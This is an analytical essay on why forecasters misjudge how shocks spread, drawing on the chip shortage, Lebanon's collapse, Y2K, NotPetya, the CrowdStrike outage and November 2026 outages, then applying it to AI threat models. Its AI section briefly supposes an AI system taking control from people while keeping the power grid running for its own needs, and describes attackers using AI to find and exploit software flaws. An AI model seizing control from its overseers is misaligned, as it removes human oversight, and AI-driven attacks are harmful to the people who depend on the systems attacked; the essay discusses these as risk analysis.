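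Leaving out behaviour usually makes models of infrastructure or supply chains too pessimistic, because people repair things and find substitutes, but it made the bank models too optimistic. A bank that hoards cash and sells doubtful bonds protects itself but passes the loss on to others, and losses spread mainly through these adjustments.

### Chips and inflation, 2021 to 2022

Carmakers cancelled computer chip orders in spring 2020 because they expected a long slump. Chip factories sold the capacity to makers of laptops and phones, and when car sales recovered within months, the carmakers had to wait for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners repeatedly raised its forecast of lost car production.

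| Estimate | Vehicles lost in 2021 | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| AlixPartners, January 2021 | 2.2 million | $61 billion |
| AlixPartners, May 2021 | 3.9 million | $110 billion |
| AlixPartners, September 2021 | 7.7 million | $210 billion |
| S&P Global, after the event | More than 9.5 million | Not estimated |

The outcome was more than four times the first forecast. Some of the gap came from new direct damage, including a fire at a Japanese chip factory in March and pandemic closures in Malaysia that summer. But manufacturers also had little slack to absorb these shocks. Making a chip takes several months, and building a chip factory takes years. The US Commerce Department found in a survey that the typical buyer's stock of critical chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Toyota had built up a reserve of several months after the 2011 earthquake and kept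 its factories running longer than most rivals, but even Toyota had to cut planned output by 40 per cent in September 2021. Other firms adapted by rewriting software for different chips or selling cars without heated seats.

With fewer new cars on sale, American used-car prices rose by 45 per cent in the year to June 2021. That month the median Fed policymaker expected inflation, on the Fed's preferred measure, to fall to 2.1 per cent in 2022, but it turned out to be close to 6 per cent.

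Economists disagree about how much of this was due to supply. Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed sorted goods and services by whether unexpected price rises came with lower sales, which suggests a supply problem, or higher sales, which suggests strong demand. In mid-2022 he attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and a third to demand, with the rest unclear. Economists working with the New York Fed used a different model and attributed about 40 per cent of inflation from 2019 to 2021 to supply constraints. In a 2023 paper, Bernanke and Blanchard gave shortages and energy and food prices a larger role in the early surge, with tight labour markets becoming more important later. The higher estimates include the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which forecasters in 2021 could not have allowed for. Underestimated spread therefore does not account for the whole error.

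Some economists then overcorrected. In June 2022 Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had rightly warned of inflation, said that controlling it would take about five years of unemployment above 5 per cent. A year later consumer price inflation had fallen to 3 per cent and unemployment was still below 4 per cent.

### Lebanon after 2019

Lebanon fixed its currency at about 1,500 pounds to the dollar in 1997. To maintain the rate, its banks attracted dollar deposits with high interest rates and lent much of the money to the central bank and the government. New deposits slowed, and in October 2019, amid mass protests, savers tried to withdraw dollars that the banks no longer had. Banks closed for two weeks and then rationed withdrawals, and the government defaulted in March 2020.

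In October 2019 the IMF forecast that Lebanon's economy would grow by about 1 per cent in 2020. In April 2020 it forecast a fall of 12 per cent. Output fell by more than 20 per cent, partly because of the pandemic and the explosion at Beirut's port that August, which killed more than 200 people. By 2023 the Lebanese pound had lost about 98 per cent of its value. The World Bank judged that the crisis might rank among the world's three worst since the mid-nineteenth century.

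Several official adjustments failed or made matters worse:

- **Subsidies.** The central bank sold dollars cheaply to importers of fuel, medicine and wheat. Traders hoarded the goods or smuggled them to Syria, and the scheme used up much of the remaining reserves before it ended.
- **Withdrawal limits.** Parliament passed no law to control the flow of money abroad, so each bank set its own rules and well-connected customers could still move money out.
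- **A rescue plan.** Politicians and bankers could not agree on who should bear losses of roughly $70 billion, and an outline deal with the IMF in 2022 stalled.

A substitute can fail along with the thing it replaces, as happened with electricity in Lebanon. By 2021 the state supplied power for only an hour or two a day in many places. Private generators had covered shorter cuts for decades, but they ran on imported diesel, which the country could no longer easily afford. That summer, hospitals warned that they were about to lose power. In October the two largest power stations ran out of fuel, and the grid shut down until the army lent them some from its own supply.

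Households and businesses adapted enough to keep most people fed. Relatives abroad sent home $6 billion to $7 billion a year, about a third of the shrunken economy. Shops priced goods in dollars, which let importers restock, and aid agencies supported a large share of residents and Syrian refugees. Households and businesses also installed solar panels, raising solar capacity from roughly 100 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,000 in 2023. These remedies favoured people with relatives abroad or savings in cash. In a World Bank survey of five regions, poverty rose from 12 per cent in 2012 to 44 per cent in 2022. Emigration brought in remittances but also reduced access to medical care, as nearly 40 per cent of doctors had left by late 2021, according to the World Health Organization.

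Lebanon lost much of its ability to supply and govern itself, but food imports continued and the army held together. It is a borderline case of collapse, and it came closer to collapse than Germany did in 2022 or any rich country did during the pandemic.

### What historians dispute

Much deeper breakdowns occurred in the distant past, but nobody recorded forecasts of them that could be scored. We can therefore use them to study how societies fail, but not to measure forecasters' errors.

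In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, all of whom must be fed and paid. The early additions bring large benefits and later ones bring less, until a society spends more and more just to maintain what it has. It then has little left for a drought or an invasion, and some of its people may do better without it. Rome's conquests once paid for themselves in plunder, but garrisons cost money every year. By about AD 270, emperors had reduced the silver in their main coin from nearly all of its weight to a few per cent. The theory is hard to use for forecasting because nobody can measure complexity or its returns well enough to say in advance when the returns have fallen too far. The Byzantine Empire cut its government and survived, which suggests that declining returns don't always lead to collapse.

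Other scholars doubt that many famous collapses happened as described. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, stresses that rulers and cities can vanish while most people and their culture carry on. The Maya abandoned many cities in the southern lowlands over a century or more, but northern cities flourished and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of the population crash that popular accounts say happened on Easter Island before Europeans arrived.

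Continuity in language or religion can hide a severe loss. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins used pottery, roof tiles and coins to argue that living standards in the western empire fell sharply. He thought they fell below pre-Roman levels in Britain. He blamed specialisation, because people who had always bought pots from distant workshops had lost the local skills to make them. This is the best historical support for the idea that dependence on others makes a collapse worse. But the western empire broke up over generations, so its fall offers little support for forecasts of collapse within weeks.

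### Conditions that make spread exceed forecasts

The cases suggest seven conditions for forecasters to look for. Most of these cases were included because they went badly, so they can't show how often the same conditions do little harm.

| Condition | Where it occurred | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that fulfils itself | Runs on short-term funding in 2008; Lebanese depositors in 2019 | Two cases |
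| Tight coupling | Overnight loans in 2008; the Iberian grid in 2025 | Two cases |
| Common-mode failure | Banks with similar mortgage securities; American meat plants in 2020 | Two cases |
| No substitute in the time available | Car chips in 2021; hospital oxygen in Manaus and Delhi | Two cases |
| Exhausted buffers | Carmakers' chip stocks; Lebanon's dollar reserves | Two cases |
| A disabled government | Lebanon after 2019 | **One case** |
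| An opponent who responds | Iran's attacks on shipping in 2026 | **One case** |

The last condition has the weakest support. The renewed fighting in July 2026 prolonged the direct damage, but that is little evidence of how far the effects of each lost barrel would spread. An opponent could also attack repairs and substitute routes, though the rerouting through Yanbu had survived up to December.

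Whether a run keeps spreading depends on whether the central bank can supply the currency people want, as well as on fear. The Fed could stop the run of March 2020 because it could create as many dollars as investors wanted. Lebanon's central bank could not do the same for its depositors, who also wanted dollars, because it could print only pounds.

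## Why forecasters misjudge spread and adjustment

Forecasters overestimated the damage that would spread from Germany's gas cut-off in 2022 and underestimated the damage that would spread from American mortgages in 2007. Most explanations of why people exaggerate cascades fit the German case much better than the American one.

### What a diagram of links leaves out

A researcher can list what an industry depends on before anything goes wrong, because the pipelines, contracts and invoices already exist. But people find or invent many replacements for an input only after it runs short, so a diagram of dependencies omits them.

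Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail on New Year's Day because their software stored years as two digits. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, repeats a consultant's point that European air traffic depended on more than two hundred systems besides air traffic control, including fuel pipelines, ticketing, baggage handling and customs clearance. A failure in any of them was likely to reduce the number of flights. If 200 such systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. But if staff can work around 95 failures in every 100, for example by writing tickets by hand, the chance of disruption is only about 10 per cent. The figure of 95 is invented, but a forecaster needs an estimate of how many failures staff can work around, and a diagram of which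 systems depend on which doesn't provide one.

The cost of repairing the software shows how hard it is to foresee an adjustment. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments share information about the problem, reports that repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. People expected the cost to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents as automatic repair tools improved. Forecasters could not count these better tools as they could programmers and lines of code, because the tools had not been written yet.

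Dependencies can be hidden too. In 2007 lenders did not know which banks would bear the mortgage losses, so a diagram of known links would have understated the danger. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be exaggerated for gas, freight or electricity, where the links are on record and most responses help, but not for a banking panic. The explanation rests on individual cases, since nobody has measured how many replacements forecasters typically miss.

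### Long chains and alternative routes

Suppose a cascade needs five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely can easily assume that the whole sequence is likely.

Psychologists have studied a related error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would occur. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension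 alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Participants also gave a higher probability to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption when the scenario included a dramatic rise in oil prices. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this result to futurists, whose predictions may sound more plausible with each added detail while becoming less probable.

The experiment doesn't show which group of analysts was wrong. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a realistic route to a diplomatic break, in which case the group with the shorter question had underestimated the risk. Researchers also dispute how general the fallacy is. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when a question asks about frequencies, such as how many cases in a hundred, rather than the probability of a single event.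 Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but much less so to his attack on the original findings. A forecaster could ask how many of a hundred similar shocks went through all five steps, though for societal collapse there are few cases to count.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the chance of only one route to collapse. A society could break down through its banks, its power grid or its food supply. If these three routes are independent and each has a 17 per cent chance of running to the end, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83^3, or about 43 per cent.

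The steps within a route may also be linked. A government that has failed to stop a bank run and failed to restart trade is probably weak, so its next failure is more likely than it would have been at the start. The second row of this table therefore raises the chance of each later step to 90 per cent.

| Chance of each step | One route | Three independent routes | Three routes that share the first step |
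|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all five | 17% | 42% | 39% |
| 70% for the first, 90% for the other four | 46% | 84% | 67% |

Links between steps raise the probability a great deal, while a shared first step lowers it, because all three routes fail if that step never happens. Korowicz's scenario has both features, since its failures in banking and trade reinforce each other but happen only if the euro breaks up.

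A sceptic can also lower a probability by dividing the same story into more steps. Five steps at 70 per cent each give a combined probability of 17 per cent. Ten steps would need to average about 84 per cent each to give the same result, so if the sceptic splits the five into ten and keeps each at 70 per cent, the combined probability drops to less than 3 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, calls this sort of error the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in the race for the Republican nomination, gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and put his chance of winning at 2 per cent. Trump won, and although one surprise can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, which Silver's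 method did not take into account.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a forecast collapse is a useful check on a vivid story, but it doesn't always favour sceptics. The result depends on whether each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and on whether the forecaster has included every route to collapse.

### How well people predict their own recovery

People often expect a misfortune to hurt longer than it does. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues attribute part of this error to immune neglect, a failure to anticipate how readily people explain away bad news and feel better.

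In one of their experiments, published in 1998, women at the University of Texas applied for a small paid job by answering questions into a microphone. Some believed that a single business student would decide, partly on the basis of questions with little relevance to the job. Others believed that three students would decide, and would reject them only if all three independently agreed that they were unsuitable. The researchers expected a rejection by one poorly informed judge to be much easier to dismiss. Thirty-nine women predicted how they would feel if they were rejected, and then every one of them received a rejection. They rated their happiness on a ten-point scale, and these are the average changes from the start of the session to ten minutes after the news:

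| Who decided | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-informed judges | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| One poorly informed judge | −1.9 | 0.0 |

The women expected to feel about equally bad in both cases, but only those with an easy excuse had fully recovered within ten minutes. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks in the table, because the groups were small and the broadest statistical test of the pattern did not reach significance. There is much stronger evidence that the women generally felt less unhappy than they had predicted.

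Other psychologists think the usual method exaggerates the error. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) argue in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that people predict fairly well how they will feel while thinking about an event, but overestimate its effect on their general mood, partly because they misunderstand the question. People asked to predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death gave an average of 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Those who had just read it reported 4.3, which was not clearly different. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before rating their feelings reported 2.9.

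Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, accuse Levine and colleagues of leaving out contrary studies and misclassifying others. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Levine and colleagues accept that people often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt. Heather Lench, one of these critics, later studied 477 students before and after the 2020 American election. Most of them had overestimated how strongly the result would affect them, according to PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*.

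These findings apply only partly to societies. A rejected applicant recovers by changing how she thinks about the rejection, but a change in managers' feelings can't restart a car factory that has no chips. The research is most relevant to forecasts in which emotion drives the cascade, such as predictions of lasting panic or despair. It may also help explain why some business owners and executives underestimated what their own firms could do, though no experiment has tested this. Immune neglect does not explain why officials were too calm in 2007.

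### Who pays for a false alarm

A warning can be justified even if the event is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a storm will do £1 billion of damage. A public warning would cost £5 million in closed shops and cancelled shifts, and would prevent half the damage if the storm came. The expected saving is 0.02 × £500 million, or £10 million, which is twice the cost. The weather service should issue the warning, although no storm will follow about 49 out of 50 such warnings. It should stay silent only if the chance of the storm is below 1 per cent. A false alarm counts against a forecaster who said the storm would come, but not against one who said a 2 per cent risk justified closing the shops.

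The people who decide whether to warn usually don't bear these costs. Shopkeepers and workers pay most of the £5 million, while the head of the weather service would take the blame for a disaster that came without warning. Someone who cared only about avoiding blame might issue the same warning at a risk of 0.1 per cent, when it would cost ten times what it was expected to save.

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that this imbalance explains much of the spending on computer repairs before 2000. A manager who proposed to wait and fix systems when they failed would have gained little if few failed, but could have lost a career if many did. A manager who paid to check everything was safe either way, because if nothing happened, they could credit the repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive, especially in the United States, and Quiggin notes that nobody faced legal action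 afterwards for spending too much. Consultants profited from the alarm, but in his view they only amplified a fear that was already well developed. Quiggin, an economist, had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, so he was also judging his own forecast.

Anderson gives a case in which sellers had more influence. Computer manufacturers sponsored research on what would happen to a company that lost its computers, since a worried customer might buy a second mainframe as a backup. Many of the papers claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. In 1993 an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days because their backup sites were also inside the police cordon. Anderson found no report of any firm going out of business as a result. A small firm could have closed without anyone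 reporting it, but widespread failures would have been hard to miss.

Other forecasters have reasons to reassure the public. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury considered lost confidence among businesses and consumers the greatest immediate threat from the Y2K computer problem. An official who believes that has a good reason to play down the risk. A central banker who predicts a run on the banks could start one. Incentives can therefore explain errors in both directions, but only if we know what each forecaster stood to lose. We also can't judge whether a particular forecast is true from the forecaster's incentives, since someone who profits from warnings can still be right.

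### The year 2000 problem

A warning can also look foolish afterwards because people acted on it. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. Programmers had saved expensive memory by writing 1998 as 98, so a program might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate. At a bank where Anderson worked in the 1980s, the security manager realised that the new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The errors would affect 180-day deposits first, 180 days before the new year, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank eventually spent a very large sum on repairs.

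Many people expected Year 2000 computer failures to cascade through power, telephone and trade networks. In September 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought breakdowns abroad could bring Americans higher energy prices, shortages and even a mild economic downturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. It was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption anywhere. The United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem, which the committee judged necessary.

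Countries that spent little on preparing for Y2K did about as well as those that spent heavily. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and its index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. In Britain, one water company spent about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England spent around a hundredth of that. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that fixing ordinary systems when they failed would have been enough.

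This comparison is good evidence that the last billions spent achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened without any repairs, because some systems in low-budget countries were repaired too. Countries that started late benefited from earlier work elsewhere, since by 1999 they could buy cheap repair tools and knew which few kinds of equipment were dangerous. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies fixed their own sites abroad, many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and staff stood ready to run some systems by hand.

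Countries also chose how much to spend, and those that relied most on computers generally spent more. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin replies that this can't explain Italy, where computers were widespread, and that countries with older systems should have had more faults. His reply is convincing for Italy but weaker for countries with few computers.

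Reporting of Y2K faults was also poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially declared no incidents although reliable news services had reported some. *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in Deseret News, reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad kept quiet out of embarrassment. Unreported faults could make the countries look more alike than they were, but nobody could have hidden a national power failure.

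The argument that Y2K warnings prevented the failures they predicted is strongest for large financial systems, where programmers found and removed errors that would have stopped real accounts from working. It is much weaker for small organisations. Anderson surveyed the systems of Cambridge University, which had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, including laboratories, medical departments and the equivalent of hotels. None of the faults found by December 1999 would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January.

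Before Y2K, analysts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and industrial equipment, would fail. Tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs are unlikely to explain much of this gap either, because the lower figure came from testing the chips. Forecasters had mainly overestimated the direct damage. So few chips failed that there was little to spread, which makes Y2K weak evidence about propagation. It is also a poor guide to sudden shocks, because people knew the date years ahead.

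Quiggin had a better test available before the event. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began financial years that ran into 2000. That implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin argued that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. There could still have been a small risk, and repairs were still under way. But the method is useful whenever a predicted problem would begin gradually, because people can check the forecast against early results while they can still change their plans.

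Warnings can also cause harm. As 2000 approached, some people stockpiled goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. The effect was small, but it could have been much larger if people had thought the banks were unprepared.

### Which forecasts people remember

A collection of failed predictions of doom doesn't show how often such predictions fail, no matter how large it gets. Failed predictions are easy to collect because they often name a date and are funny afterwards. Few people keep a forecast that a bad year would be slightly bad, or a reassuring one that turned out to be right.

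Forecasters also recall their own predictions selectively. The International Y2K Cooperation Center lists "predicting most outcomes correctly" among its achievements and cites three reports that predicted few or no serious disruptions. The earliest dates from September 1999, less than four months before the rollover, when much of the evidence was already available.

Anderson left a record that is easier to check. In July 1998 he gave the university rough probabilities for four possible outcomes, and we can score them with the Brier method. Each outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities, so a lower score is better.

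| Outcome for Britain | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious national disruption | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Lesser but significant disruption | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Disruption caused by business failures abroad | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| No measurable economic damage | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |

Anderson's total is 1.025, which is worse than the 0.75 he would have scored by giving every outcome 25 per cent. This is mostly because he expected trouble to spread from abroad. One score isn't enough to tell poor judgement from bad luck. He had also changed his mind by December 1999, when he published his reasons not to panic. He admits that the possibility of chaos helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well in 1996.

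A further bias arises because forecasters live in societies that have not collapsed. Suppose a hundred countries each face a shock with a 10 per cent chance of destroying them. About 90 survive, and people in all 90 can truthfully say that their country has always survived. If the chance had been 50 per cent, people in about 50 countries would say the same. A country's own record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Studying other countries, including Lebanon, removes much of this bias for national collapse, but not for a collapse so wide that nobody remains to study it.

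To build an unbiased sample, researchers would first choose shocks by their initial size. For each shock, they would search the same newspapers, official reports and company statements for every forecast made before a fixed date, including reassuring and forgotten ones. They would record each forecast's date, conditions and probability, the direct damage assumed, the further loss predicted and who acted on the forecast. Someone who did not know the outcome would interpret any vague wording.

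Showing that forecasters overestimate the risk of collapse would take a large sample. If a 5 per cent forecast were correct every time, it would take 59 independent cases before the chance of seeing no collapses fell below 5 per cent. Fifty countries that went through the Y2K date change with the same software and repair tools amount to far fewer than 50 independent cases.

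## AI threat models that rely on infrastructure failure

Evidence about cascades matters to an AI threat model only to the extent that the harm depends on failures spreading. In some models, nearly all of it does. For example, an attacker uses AI to shut down part of a power grid, and people die because water pumps, hospitals and food shops stop working too. If forecasters tend to overestimate propagation, they probably overestimate this kind of harm, as well as the harm in models where mass unemployment brings down banks or one failing institution brings down others.

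In other threat models, a cascade only makes the attack easier. A state might use AI to cut a neighbour's communications just before an invasion, or plotters might seize power during a long blackout. The invasion or coup does most of the harm, and it could succeed after a brief failure or without one. Evidence that failures spread less than expected therefore lowers estimates of this risk only slightly.

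Some of the gravest AI threat models do not depend on cascading infrastructure failure. A pathogen designed with AI's help could kill millions by infection alone, as COVID-19 did while supply chains mostly kept working. An AI system capable of taking control from people could do so while the power grid kept running, and would have a reason to keep it running because it would need electricity itself. The German gas and American mortgage cases therefore provide almost no evidence about either danger.

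Suppose an analyst puts the chance of catastrophe from cascading infrastructure failure at 2 per cent, and from a pathogen or a takeover at 3 per cent. If the analyst halves the first estimate because of the record on cascades, the total falls only from about 5 per cent to about 4.

### The argument in five steps

The argument that AI could bring down a society through its infrastructure runs as follows:

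1. AI finds or exploits software flaws much faster than people can fix them.
2. Many operators fail at about the same time.
3. The failures spread to other sectors.
4. Recovery takes longer than people can manage without the services.
5. The society suffers lasting harm, such as hunger or the loss of working government.

The evidence is strong at the top of this list and gets weaker further down.

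### Finding flaws

AI has sped up the search for flaws. In an October advisory, the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. Brett Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that AI had helped find the flaws and that attackers were exploiting them within days. He adds that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November. That month Google said it had, for the first time, identified attackers using AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no human involved, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Trust, but prepare*.

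A long list of patches is partly good news because each one fixes a flaw, but releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes attackers using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. An organisation that is slow to install a patch can therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

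Being able to break into a website also doesn't mean an attacker can stop a power station. Robert Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that one hacking group spent months mapping how American infrastructure controls its physical equipment. Another group attacked renewable energy sites in Poland in December 2025. Polish investigators found that about 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with their grid operators but kept generating electricity. The first step in these threat models is well supported for ordinary software, but much less so for the machinery that delivers power and water.

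### Hitting many operators at once

Two incidents before the recent advances in AI show how one piece of software can disable thousands of organisations. Both spread through updates that customers trusted.

On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence used the update system of a Ukrainian tax program to distribute NotPetya, malware that spread on its own through company networks and made data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. Hospitals, banks, power companies, airports and ministries in Ukraine lost the use of computers, as did multinationals with offices there. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, roughly what the world economy produced in an hour that year.

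Maersk, the Danish shipping company, carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade when it lost almost its entire computer network in the attack. Its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile they booked and tracked cargo by hand, partly through personal email and WhatsApp, and the chairman said volumes fell by only 20 per cent. Maersk lost up to $300 million. It was also lucky, because the only surviving copy of some essential network data was in its office in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

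NotPetya also did serious harm to firms it never infected. Economists at the Federal Reserve calculated that customers of the infected firms lost about four times as much profit as the infected firms did. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, and many borrowed from their banks to cover the shortfall. This is strong evidence of propagation, and a forecast that counted only the infected firms would have missed most of the lost profit. Still, Ukraine's economy grew by more than 2 per cent in 2017, the year of the attack.

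The second incident, on 19 July 2024, was an accident. The American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already received it. They were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

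Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. About 97 per cent of the machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online within six days. Doctors used paper records in the meantime, and some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered sooner. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in total.

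The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure among organisations that had bought the same product, so it supports the second step of the argument much more than the third.

### Failures in several sectors: November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages in the United States looked to many people like the start of a cascade. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein lists nine of them in *Incidents in the news* (2026). The table shows the seven with the most detail, and some durations come from EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

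| Service | Began | Reported cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | 12 November | Hidden defect exposed by heavy load | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Air traffic control network | 13 November | Overload, possibly from a new router | Flights held for over 4 hours |
| Workday (payroll and staff records) | 13 November | Backup site altered live databases | Not stated |
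| United Airlines | 16 November | Not disclosed | About 1.5 hours |
| JPMorgan Chase payments | 16 November | Software bug | Less than a day |
| NSA internal network | 17 November | Patch for PHP flaws | About 3 days |
| Apple services | 17 November | Internal update | Less than a day |

The Microsoft outage was a cascade within one company. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a defect that made servers stop responding under load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to servers that also handled email, and North American offices were at their busiest. None of this would normally have caused trouble. But as servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to others with the same defect, adding to their load. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of servers had stopped responding. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365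 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries.

The air traffic failure destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide as a precaution, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) counts it as only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Controllers accepted much of this large, visible disruption so that a network fault would not endanger planes in the air. The FAA then paused the router installations connected to the stop, according to Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026).

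Few of these failures caused another. The effects of JPMorgan's bug did spread, delaying transfers involving other banks, but the disruption lasted less than a day. Workday's problem began in the backup system meant to protect it. There is no sign that the email outage grounded the planes, or that either delayed the payments. Officials and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The total cost is still unknown.

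The cluster may also have looked more unusual than it was. In a 2026 KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, 40 per cent of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic systems. After two very large outages made the news, journalists had more reason to report the sign-in problem at the hotel chain Marriott that Hochstein also listed.

### How a security fix can cause an outage

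AI probably contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages, though even this link is uncertain. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that after October's PHP alert, some systems did not restart properly when staff patched them, and that this had happened at the NSA. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that one source said the network had been unstable for weeks.

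The NSA adapted to the network disruptions by staggering arrivals at its headquarters so that tens of thousands of people would not log in at once. It also expected backup centres elsewhere to take on more of the work. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, cites two sources who said that intelligence work at an affected site in Georgia did not suffer.

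VandeHei and Allen relay a report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers rushed patching had contributed to several of the outages. Hochstein notes that reports have explicitly linked only the NSA's outage to rushed patching.

A patch changes software that other software depends on, so it can break something its developers never tested. As a company technology chief, Goldstein used to delay patches so that other organisations would find such problems first. He argues that waiting is now too risky. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million outage, and waiting two weeks would remove nine-tenths of that risk. Waiting then saves $90,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, waiting makes sense only if it raises the chance of an attack by less than 0.09 percentage points. When attackers strike within days, waiting probably raises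 the chance by more than that, so a well-run company may rightly accept more outages.

Delaying a patch also works only if other companies install it first. If every company installs the same patch on the same day, a faulty one disables them all, as CrowdStrike's did. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose how early to receive them.

### Recovery and lasting harm

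In all these cases, operators restored most services within hours or days, usually while staff did part of the work by hand. Attacks on power grids have followed the same pattern so far. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches manually.

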